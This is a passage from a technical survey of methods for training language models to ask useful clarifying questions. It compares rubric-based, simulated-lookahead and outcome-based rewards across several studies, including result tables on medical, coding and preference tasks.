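Training with GRPO raised the accuracy of the same Qwen model on incomplete requests from 33.2% to 61.5%. GPT-4.1 scored 49.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.7%. The share of conversations in which Qwen obtained everything on the list before answering rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on similar conversations reached only 42.5% accuracy and halved the model's score on a separate test of health conversations.

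Asking better questions doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the trained model also got much better at complete questions, where it had nothing to ask. On one set of medical exam questions, its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 93.6%, perhaps partly because the training data included questions from other medical exams. The turn scores were also less reliable than the final ones. When three judge models scored the same 50 conversations, pairs of judges agreed on 96–98% of final answers but only 60–80% of the scores for earlier turns.

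### Measuring what matters before writing the rubric

In *Asking What Matters*, the researchers first measured which missing information affects the result. They took reports of software faults, removed different kinds of information and had a programming agent attempt 700 of the incomplete versions. The agent solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when nothing was missing. A statistical model then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. Details of the error itself, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, came out highest, though the margins of error overlapped. (The paper gives two figures for how often vague reports lack these details, 65% and 33%, so it is unclear whether users most often omit what matters most.)

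The researchers also studied which questions users could answer. They counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the incomplete one didn't. "Share the stack trace", which asks for the program's record of where it failed, is usually answerable, but "What is the middleware execution order?" usually isn't, because it asks about the program's inner workings.

CLARITI is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to write a set of questions before the programming agent starts work. A judge with the complete report gives the set four scores, based on whether the questions avoid asking for known facts, are specific to this fault, can be answered by the user and concern the kinds of information that matter most. The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set that fails one check gets zero for the later ones. This takes much less computation than an outcome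 reward, which would require running the programming agent to the end for every set of questions.

The table shows the results on 250 incomplete reports, all with the same programming agent.

| Source of the questions | Questions per report | Share answerable | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | – | – | 22.4% |
| CLARITI after fine-tuning only | 1.5 | 38% | 24.2% |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 2.5 | 34% | 24.4% |
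| CLARITI without the relevance score | 2.2 | 39% | 32.0% |
| CLARITI with all four scores | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| Complete report, no questions needed | – | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI's questions recovered three quarters of the performance lost to missing information. The rubric's weights come from measured effects on success, so it resembles the short medical checklists that kept only the items that distinguish between diagnoses. It also shares a weakness with checklists, because a question about the error earns the same high weight for every fault, even when another detail matters more.

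### Scoring the reasoning behind a question

Studies of doctors suggest that the diagnoses they have in mind predict success better than the questions they ask. *MIND* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores something similar, the reasoning behind each question, in a model that conducts psychiatric interviews. The model writes out its reasoning before each question, and a judge rates from 0 to 2 how well that reasoning organizes the symptoms, weighs competing diagnoses and justifies the next step. The model also earns rewards for settling open diagnostic points and for a correct final diagnosis.

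The trained 8-billion-parameter model sorted 69.0% of simulated patients, based on 400 real records, into the correct one of four broad categories, compared with 60.2% for the best competing system. Without the rubric-based reward for reasoning, accuracy was 65.3%, a difference of 3.7 points, or about 15 patients. With a second patient simulator, the reward added 3.8 points. These gains suggest that the reward did more than teach the model to write careful-sounding reasoning that has little to do with its questions.

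### Learning the look of a good question

ALFA gives the clearest sign that questions can be rated higher without being more useful. Li, Mun and colleagues trained several versions of the smaller model with PPO. One used a reward model that combined all six attributes, and GPT-4o preferred its questions to the untrained model's 98% of the time. Another averaged the weights of six models, each trained on one attribute, and won only 65% of its comparisons. Yet the first version led to the right diagnosis in 84.4% of cases, and the second in 86.8%. The difference is only about seven cases, but if the ratings measured usefulness, the first version should have been well ahead.

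Healthcare workers, including nurses, pharmacists and physicians, also preferred the first version's questions, as GPT-4o did, with a win rate of 86%. In one case, a 24-year-old man who took Zoloft, an antidepressant, woke up drenched in sweat. The question they ranked highest, which sounds attentive and thorough, was whether the sweating felt like intense heat or mild warmth, and which parts of the body it affected. Sweating is a known side effect of Zoloft, so asking whether it got worse after he started the drug might have been more useful.

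Li, Mun and colleagues offer another explanation. The simulated patient knew only what had come up in the original forum thread, so a good question that nobody there had asked got no useful answer. This would hurt the first version most if its questions differed most from those on the forum. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with simulated patients that have complete medical histories.

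Covering more of a checklist doesn't guarantee better answers either. *When and What to Ask* trained a second model on requests that contained false claims, which the model had to correct before answering. On new requests of this kind, it dealt with every false claim in 89% of conversations and answered 55% correctly. The model trained on incomplete requests dealt with every false claim in only 64% of conversations, but answered 63% correctly.

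CLARITI's scores are also hard to reconcile with its results. Dropping answerability from the reward lowered success by 12 points, although the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. The researchers attribute the drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's instructions. But GPT-5 asked more than three unanswerable questions per report, and the agent did almost as well with GPT-5's questions as with CLARITI's. Answerability probably matters, but the answerability score seems to miss much of what made the reward work.

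ALFA, CLARITI and MIND all improved the final result in tests that kept much of the rest of the system fixed, which suggests that the models learned more than how to make questions look good. The risk of learning only that grows when training optimizes heavily for the ratings, as with ALFA's PPO versions, and nobody checks whether the answers also improve.

### Asking too much

Rewarding a model for asking questions can also make it ask when it doesn't need to. *When and What to Ask* includes a test with both vague and clear tasks. The Qwen model answered every clear task directly before training, but only 62.5% of them after training on incomplete requests and 50% after training on false claims. However, all the percentages reported for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight such tasks.

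The 400 test requests with false claims provide stronger evidence. The model trained on such requests asked at least one unnecessary question in 46% of these conversations after it had dealt with everything on the list, up from below 1% before training. The model trained on incomplete requests did this in 21% of the conversations about false claims, but in only 3% of those about incomplete requests.

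The training set-up probably encouraged this. Every training request had something missing or false, so the model never practised on a request it should simply answer. The formula for the turn reward also doesn't account for whether the user has already supplied a point. And if training adds up the rewards over a conversation, two questions that each cover half the list earn 1.6 in total, compared with 1 for a single question that covers everything.

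*SpeakRL* acknowledges that it has no penalty for unnecessary questions either. Its conversations still shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8, because asking early avoided failed attempts later. The test bookings came from the same source as the training data, so the results give little evidence of how the model would handle clear requests elsewhere. ALFA can't show whether training leads to unnecessary questions, because a fixed model decided when its conversations ended.

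Over-asking therefore comes more from particular rewards and training data than from rubrics in general. Zhang and colleagues' DialogGRPO subtracts a penalty for every turn, and the model it trained rarely asked questions when a request was complete. CLARITI loses reward for asking about known facts. For one bug in a plotting library, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none.

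## Judging a question by simulating the rest of the conversation

With lookahead feedback, developers can judge a question by having simulated users reply to it and checking whether the model's final answers improve. They don't have to list the qualities of a good question in advance. The result depends on how the simulated users behave and how the model uses their replies.

### Three users who send the same words

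Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this idea on factual questions, many of them ambiguous. Suppose three simulated users ask "Who played Annie?", each meaning a different film (1982, 1999 or 2014). Each user replies to each candidate clarifying question, and the model then answers that user. A candidate's score is the share of users who get the name they wanted.

| First message | Replies from the 1982, 1999 and 2014 users | Final answers | Score |
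|---|---|---|---|
| "Aileen Quinn" | – | Quinn for everyone | 1/3 |
| "Do you mean a film or the stage show?" | film, film, film | Quinn for everyone | 1/3 |
| "Do you mean the 2014 film?" | no, no, yes | Quinn, Quinn, Wallis | 2/3 |
| "Which year's film do you mean?" | 1982, 1999, 2014 | Quinn, Morton, Wallis | 3/3 |

The question about the year ranks highest. The question about the stage show loses to the direct answer, which wins ties.

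These scores estimate the value of information, assuming every meaning is equally likely. If nine in ten people who ask about Annie mean the 1982 film, "Aileen Quinn" is right for 90% of them but still scores 1/3. The tie rule also barely penalizes asking. With ten possible meanings, a question that helps one more user than the direct answer does ranks above it, even if the other nine users gain nothing from replying.

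### Single-turn against double-turn preferences

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three small models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma). Each model first learned to ask questions by training on examples that GPT-4 had written. It then wrote six candidate questions for each request, and the researchers used DPO to train it on pairs of these. They got the single-turn preferences by ranking the candidates with Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million ratings of single replies, and the double-turn preferences by ranking them on their simulated outcomes.

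The table shows results on 1,960 test questions from AmbigQA. The F1 score measures, from 0 to 100, how well the system's answers match the ones different users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after learning from examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, with single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, with double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

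Double-turn preferences did better by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Single-turn preferences helped Llama 2 but made little difference to Gemma, and Llama 3 did slightly worse with them than with the examples alone.

This fits the argument that history-only judges struggle to recognize useful questions, but the two judges differed in more than how far ahead they looked. The double-turn ranking used the correct answers, which Starling never saw. Starling is also a general reward model, not one built to compare clarifying questions. A history-only judge that had the correct answers might have closed part of the gap.

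How the simulation measures success matters too. The researchers also ranked questions by how probable the correct answers became after the simulated replies, instead of by whether the model gave them. With Llama 3 this worked almost as well (35.9), but with Llama 2 it did worse than Starling (27.2).

Some of the improvement may not come from clarification. On the 788 test questions with only one correct answer, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first, after double-turn training. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the correct answer even when the request is unambiguous. But their simulated users know the answer, and people who ask factual questions usually don't. If someone asks when a bridge opened and the model responds "Before or after 1900?", a simulated user who knows the date can say "after", which is a hint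 that a real user who doesn't know the date couldn't give. The researchers discard replies that contain the answer, but not replies that only hint at it.

Another version of the model learned to choose between asking and answering. Zhang, Knox and Choi report that it made this choice 3% more accurately than existing methods. With Llama 2, it correctly identified when it could answer directly 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for choosing at random while asking equally often. It was only slightly better than random at identifying the questions that people had labelled ambiguous (53.7% against 52.1%). This is partly because the method rewards asking only when the model can use the reply, and a model may be unable to answer an ambiguous question even after the user clarifies it.

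The test allows only one question per conversation, so it can't reward a question that is useful only when followed by another. In the cable example, asking about the laptop's socket helps only if the assistant also asks about the monitor's, so the question would tie with a direct answer, which counts as a loss.

### Looking several turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend lookahead to longer conversations. For each candidate message, they simulate three continuations of up to two further turns and average the scores:

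$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big(S_k - \min(\lambda N_k, 1) + J_k\Big).$$

Here $S_k$ is the result of the task, such as whether the final code passes its tests. $N_k$ is the length of the conversation, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length, and $J_k$ is an AI judge's rating of how engaging the assistant was. The cable example needs two further turns to reach a recommendation. In the first, the user describes the laptop's socket and the assistant asks about the monitor's. In the second, the user replies and the assistant recommends a cable or an adapter.

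In one example, a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply supplies code immediately, but the code also removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The other asks about the user's preferences. An AI judge of helpfulness favoured the code. Scoring only the immediate result gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With lookahead, the question scored much higher, especially when the simulation covered two or three further turns.

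Wu and colleagues also trained models on a document-editing task with and without lookahead. Lookahead led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction. The scoring formula was the same in both cases, so this comparison isolates the effect of lookahead better than the one with Starling.

Task performance improved modestly. Their best model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, solved 13.0% of the coding tasks, compared with 9.3% for the untrained model and 11.0% for the untrained model when instructed to ask questions. In mathematics, the figures were 16.5%, 11.0% and 12.5%. Interaction scores rose much more, but the reward included an AI judge's rating of interaction, so training partly optimized a measure similar to the one used in the test.

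People also preferred the trained model. In a study with 201 participants, each person wrote a document with one of the three versions. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than users of the untrained one. Of the trained model's users, 56.9% rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. Participants complained that the version with the instruction repeated its questions, and some said that the trained model asked for information they had already given. Everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the study doesn't show how people with a quick request would react.

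The model trained on coding also asked for clarification more often on a different task, including when it didn't need to. On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, and on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%.

### Contrasting whole conversations

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from human conversations that show whether each request calls for a question or an answer. Its method, ACT, pairs the human response with one that takes the opposite action. If the human asked a question, for example, a language model writes a premature answer as the rejected response.

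ACT then updates the pairs as the model learns. The model writes its own response to the request. If it answers when it should have asked, or asks when it should have answered, its response becomes the rejected one. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes the preferred response if that answer is correct and the rejected one if it is wrong. DPO trains the model on the updated pair.

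The table shows how much the simulation contributed with only 50 training conversations about financial tables. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Training | Choosing whether to ask | Quality of answers after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT without simulated conversations | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Simulation hardly affected when the model asked questions, which is unsurprising because the human conversations had already determined that. It mainly improved the answers that followed. The model may have learned to ask better questions or to make better use of the replies, but the experiment can't separate these because the preferred exchange contains both. ACT's lead over fine-tuning in answer quality fell from 13.7 points to 5.3 with 250 conversations, so its advantage may be greatest when examples are scarce.

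### When the model wastes the reply

A good question can look useless if the model ignores the reply. Suppose the model asks "Which year's film do you mean?" but then answers "Aileen Quinn" whatever the user says. The question scores 1/3, the same as answering directly, and the tie goes to the direct answer. Training therefore discourages the question before the model has learned to use the reply.

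Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the general reason. If the model will give the same answer $y$ whatever it hears, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\big[\mathbb{E}[R(y) \mid h,a,o]\big] = \mathbb{E}[R(y) \mid h].$$

Replies may raise or lower the expected score of $y$, but these changes average out to zero.

Some models are good at deciding when to ask but make poor use of the replies. Chen, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 250 of the conversations about financial tables. It scored 88.0 on choosing whether to ask, but its answers after asking scored only 10.2. The same model's answers scored 49.7 without fine-tuning, when its instructions included ten example conversations. Lookahead feedback that continued the conversations with the fine-tuned model would have rejected many reasonable questions.

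Zhang, Knox and Choi avoid much of this problem by having a separate model answer after the clarification. The answering model is the same for every set of preferences, so differences in the final answers reflect differences in the questions. When they merged the two models into one, F1 fell by 2 to 4 points.

The simulation can also use a stronger model than the one being trained. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the assistant when creating their stored training conversations, so the scores measured how useful a question was to GPT-4o, which may make better use of a reply than a small Llama model. A later stage of training used Llama itself in the simulations. Its coding success rate rose from 12.3% to 13.0%, though the additional training may explain the increase.

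### What the simulations cost

Lookahead takes much more computation than judging a question directly. With six candidate questions and three possible meanings, Zhang, Knox and Choi's method needs 18 simulated replies and 18 final answers for one request. In *CollabLLM*, three continuations of two turns each add up to 12 messages per candidate. Comparing two candidates at each of five turns therefore takes up to 120 simulated messages for one training conversation.

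Simulating every possibility quickly becomes impractical. If the assistant has three possible questions at each turn and the user has three possible replies to each, there are $9^4 = 6{,}561$ different conversations after four turns. Developers therefore sample a few continuations, which makes the scores noisy. Suppose one message leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%. With three continuations for each, the better message scores higher only 54% of the time, the two tie 28% of the time, and the worse message scores higher 18% of the time. Training can average out such errors over many conversations, but any single preference may well be wrong.

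### Estimating a question's value during the conversation

An assistant can also run these simulations while talking to a user, without training on the results. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this with REVOIR, a system that estimates the value of information before each message:

1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and rates how well each one fits the conversation.
2. It proposes five questions.
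3. For each question, it simulates a reply from a user with each of the five intentions.
4. It updates its belief after each simulated reply, drafts an answer and estimates how well that answer would serve the user.
5. It asks the best question if the expected result, minus the cost of the user's effort, is better than that of answering now.

The user sees only the chosen message, but the system has simulated 25 replies to produce it.

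In one test, an assistant plans cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences when its instructions included examples of other users' preferences. This was about 13 points more than a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied 49.5%.

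REVOIR gained less on ambiguous factual questions. With a small Llama model, direct answers scored 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, while REVOIR scored between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on how much user effort it was allowed to require. Simply instructing the model to reason before each step also reached 0.54. A version that chose questions by information gain never scored above 0.54, even with roughly nine questions per conversation. A model fine-tuned to ask questions scored 0.45, below direct answering. REVOIR's main advantage over information gain was therefore that it needed fewer questions, an average of 5.6 at its highest score.

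REVOIR also adapted when users could correct a wrong answer. Its conversations then needed only two to four questions and corrections in total, and its answers were of similar quality. Every other method needed more clarifications when corrections were possible than when they weren't. Longer reasoning alone didn't make GPT-5.4-mini as flexible. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried it, the model asked very few questions and its answers did not consistently improve.

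Like the debating panel in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, REVOIR needs extra computation at every turn but no retraining. A developer can also increase the penalty for asking a question at any time. But REVOIR evaluates only one question at a time, so it would make the same mistake as a one-step judge in the cable example. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it only with simulated users.

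### How simulated users differ from real ones

All these methods can mislead if simulated users don't reply as real people would. A simulated user who always replies makes questions look more useful than they are. Suppose a direct answer would be right 80% of the time, and asking a question leads to the right answer for everyone who replies. If a quarter of real users leave when asked, asking succeeds 75% of the time, which is worse than answering directly, but in a simulation where nobody leaves, it succeeds 100% of the time. A simulated user who volunteers every detail makes questions look less useful, because the assistant has less left to ask about. An overly cooperative simulator could therefore teach a model to ask either too much or too little.

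In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did. These models tended to give complete information at the start and rarely complained when the assistant made a mistake. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the human ones.

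The people in this study were also playing a role, so they may have been more patient than customers with real problems. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) used real chats instead in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They had a language model describe how users behaved in 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations, grouped similar descriptions, and compared how often each kind of behaviour occurred among real and simulated users. On their scale, where 0 means no difference, two groups of real users in coding conversations differed by 0.028. The closest of the 24 simulators, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. The gaps were larger in writing conversations.

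*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants were worse at simulating users. The researchers also trained models specifically to imitate users. When these models played the user in coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more optimistic and concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in testing assistants. Simulators may well be good enough to rank assistants if they make the tasks easier for every assistant by a similar amount. Training with simulators is riskier because, over thousands of conversations, a model can learn to exploit simulator habits that real users don't have.

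### Making simulated users more realistic

The easiest remedy is to give the simulated users better instructions. Wu and colleagues already told theirs to be vague at first, make as little effort as possible and occasionally make mistakes, but instructions seem to have limited effect. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a simulated searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real ones. Instructions to be brief changed the length, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated users from real ones. Changing the model's weights narrowed the gap much more.

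Instructions can even make a simulator less realistic. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more lifelike role for GPT-5-mini and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

Fine-tuning on real conversations has its own problems. The four specialized simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested resembled people less than the best general-purpose models did. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. The specialized simulators also had trouble following the detailed instructions for each task, which matters if a simulated user must stick to one hidden intention while answering questions about it. Another option is to combine simulators. Mehri and colleagues found that a mix of two simulators with different habits came closer to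 real users than either one alone.

For training, the most important question is whether a more realistic simulator produces an assistant that works better with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of one small model with different simulated users. They scored whole conversations instead of single questions, but lookahead feedback relies on the same kinds of simulator. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one on 1,024 tasks from real chats, judged by AI, and in a study with 283 people.

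| Simulated users in training | Wins with AI judges | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|
| Model playing a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, with opening messages from real users | 59.9% | – |
| Model playing users with varied personalities | 61.3% | – |
| Model fine-tuned on real chats | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Larger model fine-tuned on real chats | 75.0% | – |

Real opening messages and varied personalities helped, but fine-tuning on real chats helped more. A larger model made a better simulator only if it was fine-tuned. When tested with people, the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing model did no better than the untrained one.

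Developers can detect part of this problem without studying real users. When Suh and colleagues tested both assistants with the simplest role-playing simulator, the assistants scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained on role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. Testing an assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained with can therefore reveal weaknesses that don't show up with its training simulator. Zhou and colleagues recommend also having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks.

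The 50.6% result seems to conflict with *CollabLLM*, which also used role-playing models as simulated users but produced an assistant that did well with people. The two studies' assistants differed in size and training, but how people judged them may also matter. In *CollabLLM*, participants used one assistant throughout and rated it both during the conversation and at the end. In Suh and colleagues' study, participants saw two replies side by side at every turn and chose one using only the conversation so far, so they may have undervalued questions that would have helped later.

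## Rewarding only the final result, and adding a mark for each turn

Developers can avoid judging individual questions by rewarding only the final result. A question can't earn this reward just by sounding useful, because the score depends on whether the user ends up with the right answer. But one score for a whole conversation doesn't show which of its questions helped.

### Four attempts at one request

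In the cable example, the assistant must ask about both the laptop's socket (A) and the monitor's (B) to know whether to recommend a cable or an adapter. Suppose it may now ask up to three questions, and sometimes wastes one asking whether the user's desk is white (D). A right recommendation earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The table shows four attempts at the same request. Their rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, which give the advantages in the last column.

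| Attempt | Questions | Recommendation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | right | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | D, A, B | right | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | A, D | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | D | wrong | 0 | −1 |

GRPO applies each attempt's advantage to every turn in that attempt. In the second attempt, training therefore reinforces the question about the desk as strongly as the two useful questions. In the third, it discourages the question about the laptop, although the mistake was failing to ask about the monitor as well.

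Over many attempts, these errors average out. Even in these four attempts, the advantages add up to +2 for B, +1 for A and −1 for D. A question that improves the chance of success occurs more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so its average advantage is higher. The average also reflects what happens later in the conversation, so outcome reward can give A credit for making B useful, which a judge who looks one step ahead can't do.

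But the averaging can take many attempts. Suppose a useful question leads to success 60% of the time and a wasted one 50% of the time. Each question needs about 130 attempts for a 95% chance that the useful one has the better record. With success rates of 55% and 50%, each needs about 540, because halving the difference quadruples the number of attempts. Training doesn't have to test every question separately, since reinforcing one question also makes similar ones more likely. Still, when a model words its questions freely, training rarely provides a comparison between two of them from the same point in a conversation.

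### Copying the best of ten conversations

A simple way to use an outcome score is to keep the best conversations and train on them. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) did this in *STaR-GATE* with everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. They gave each simulated user a detailed life story, and GPT-4, which could see the story, wrote an ideal answer for that user. For an astrophysicist at a remote research station, the ideal answer included checking the internet connection before the interview.

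The model being trained, a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral, couldn't see the life story. It had ten conversations with each user about each request, asking up to three questions in each. A conversation's score was the probability that the untrained model assigned to the ideal answer after reading the conversation. Training then taught the model to ask the questions from the highest-scoring conversation, including any that had contributed nothing.

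After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the untrained model's on 72% of tasks. Much of this gain depended on the trained model using the replies better. When the untrained model wrote final answers from the trained model's conversations, they beat the answers it wrote from its own conversations only 57% of the time. After a third round, they won 50% of the time, no better than chance.

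The questions probably improved. With each round, the conversations made the ideal answer more probable, and the effect was much larger when the replies came from the right user than from a random one. The untrained model apparently failed to use helpful information already in its context. Andukuri and colleagues also tried training on the questions alone, but the model lost the ability to answer and the win rate fell. They avoided this by also training it on its own answers.

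Training on only the best conversation discards the information in the other nine. In *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) train on every conversation, weighted by its reward. If all rewards lie between 9 and 10, these weights barely distinguish good conversations from bad ones, so a second version of the method first subtracts the average reward for the task. Both versions give every message in a conversation the same weight. They report major gains over copying the best conversation, and over a form of DPO that picks the better message at each step. Their conversations had only three steps, so few other messages affected the weight given to a wasted one.

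### Higher rewards without better questions

Zou and colleagues found that outcome reward can fail in longer conversations. In MediQ, their medical task, they counted the new clinical facts that each question brought out. In another task, a model learns a user's taste in films by asking which of two films the user prefers, and the user judges them only by a few features. If one film is better on every feature, the model can predict the answer and learns nothing from it, so they counted a comparison as informative only if each film was better on at least one feature.

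They trained small models with PPO and an outcome reward. Rewards rose on both tasks, but the questions became no more informative, and sometimes less so. In a version of the film task with three features per comparison, the trained model's questions scored 0.05 on a scale where 1 means every comparison was informative.

PPO's critic could in principle have helped, since it predicts the final reward from each point in the conversation. But with the settings used here, a turn's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before that turn. If the critic predicts 0.5 before the question about the desk and the recommendation is right, the wasted question still gets an advantage of +0.5.

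In MediQ, a model can raise its reward without asking better questions, because the case description and the list of possible answers already contain information it can use. To test how much the patient's replies mattered, Zou and colleagues replaced all of them with "unknown".

| | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal replies | 41.25% | 61.00% |
| All replies "unknown" | 30.50% | 55.50% |
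| Difference (points) | 10.75 | 5.50 |

Training raised accuracy by 25 points even when the patient revealed nothing. The model also stuck more closely to its initial judgement, and its score for consistency rose from 78.7 to 92.8. (The paper's main results give 50.50% for outcome-only training on MediQ, so the 61.00% probably comes from a different run or setting.)

Zou and colleagues conclude that the replies had less influence on the model's decisions after training. But the replies made less difference partly because the model had fewer mistakes left to correct. Before training, normal replies removed about 15% of the errors the model made without them, compared with about 12% after training. The test is therefore better evidence that training failed to improve the model's use of conversation than that it made the model much worse at it.

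### Why asking and using answers can stall together

According to Zou and colleagues, the cause is that asking good questions and using the answers depend on each other. Suppose a useful question leads to success 90% of the time if the model uses the reply, and 50% if it doesn't. A wasted question also leads to success 50% of the time. If the model uses only one reply in ten, the useful question succeeds 54% of the time, and it takes about 840 attempts with each question to tell the two apart with 95% probability. If the model uses nine replies in ten, the useful question succeeds 86% of the time, and fewer than ten attempts with each are enough.

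Conversely, a model that rarely asks a useful question gets few informative replies, so it has little chance to learn to use them. Outcome reward then mainly reinforces whatever works without the replies, such as guessing well from the case description.

To test the first half of this explanation, they kept the questions and replies fixed and changed only how the replies affected the final decision. Informative questions correlated much more strongly with higher rewards when a fixed rule or a stronger model updated the beliefs than when the model in training did. Since the questions were the same, the way the model handled the replies had hidden their value.

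They also give a mathematical version. Let $I$ be the amount by which the model's questions would raise a perfect reasoner's confidence in the true answer. Let $C$ be the amount by which the model's own confidence in it rises during a conversation, counting only the increases. When both are small, one training step of size $\eta$ can raise them by at most about

$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\,C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C),$$

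where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants that depend on the problem. If $C$ is close to zero, the questions can hardly improve, and if both are close to zero, neither can the use of replies.

At best, the two skills grow exponentially, which is slow at first because both start at a low level. The result gives a minimum number of training steps a model needs to stop being stuck, but doesn't show that it stays stuck forever. It also relies on several assumptions, including that harmful changes in belief don't depend on which question the model asked.

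### Shifting credit within an episode

Zou and colleagues keep the outcome reward and use their plus and minus marks to shift credit between the turns of an episode. If an episode has three good questions and one bad one, each good question gets a weight of ⅓ and the bad one gets −1. Training multiplies these weights by a strength $\lambda$ of 0.6 and adds them to the advantages. The table shows the resulting advantages.

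| | Each good question | Bad question |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from the marks | ⅓ | −1 |
| Successful episode (advantage +1) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Failed episode (advantage −1) | −0.8 | −1.6 |

Training still reinforces the bad question in the successful episode, but only a third as strongly as the good ones. If successes and failures are equally common, the outcome part cancels out and leaves 0.2 for each good question and −0.6 for the bad one. The model therefore gets a signal about its questions even while it uses replies too poorly for those questions to affect the outcome. Zou and colleagues found that training improved slowly when the marks for each turn were too weak, and often became unstable and eventually collapsed when they were too strong.

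They tried marking only the questions, and marking both the questions and the belief updates. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with scores out of 100.

| Task | Untrained | Outcome reward only | Marks on questions | Marks on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, two features | 15.00 | 24.00 | 46.00 | 49.33 |
| Films, three features | 10.00 | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 |
| MediQ | 39.00 | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 |
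| Troubleshooting, easy | 24.33 | 37.33 | 43.67 | 41.00 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 13.33 | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 |

The paper reports notable improvements over outcome reward alone in 27 of 28 comparisons, which cover seven tasks, two models and both kinds of marking. The smallest change was a gain of 0.4 points. Marking belief updates as well as questions helped in 11 of 14 cases. On MediQ, it helped Qwen but lowered Llama's score from 71.75 to 70.75, which was still above the 63.50 Llama scored with outcome reward alone.

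The method also helped in simulated telecom support, where both the assistant and the customer can carry out repairs. With outcome reward alone, the assistant learned to talk the customer through repairs and used its own tools less. This solved some tasks, but those that needed the assistant's tools remained hard. After 70 training steps, the assistant's average reward was 0.20, compared with 0.50 when it was also given a mark for each turn.

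### What the marks measure

The rules for awarding marks differ between tasks. An asterisk in the table shows where a rule needs the true answer.

| Task | Question gets a plus if | Belief update gets a plus if |
|---|---|---|
| Films | each film is better on at least one feature | the model's estimate moves closer to the user's real tastes* |
| MediQ, patient gives information | the question isn't a repeat | the model's confidences change at least as much as they would have after "unknown" |
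| MediQ, patient can't answer | never | the correct answer's lead over the others stays the same* |
| Troubleshooting, user says yes or no | the user says yes | confidence in the true fault rises* |

None of the rules for questions requires the true answer. The rule for films doesn't require the user's reply either, so a history-only judge could apply it. The other marks for questions are hindsight feedback, and an ordinary chat log would often contain enough information to produce similar feedback.

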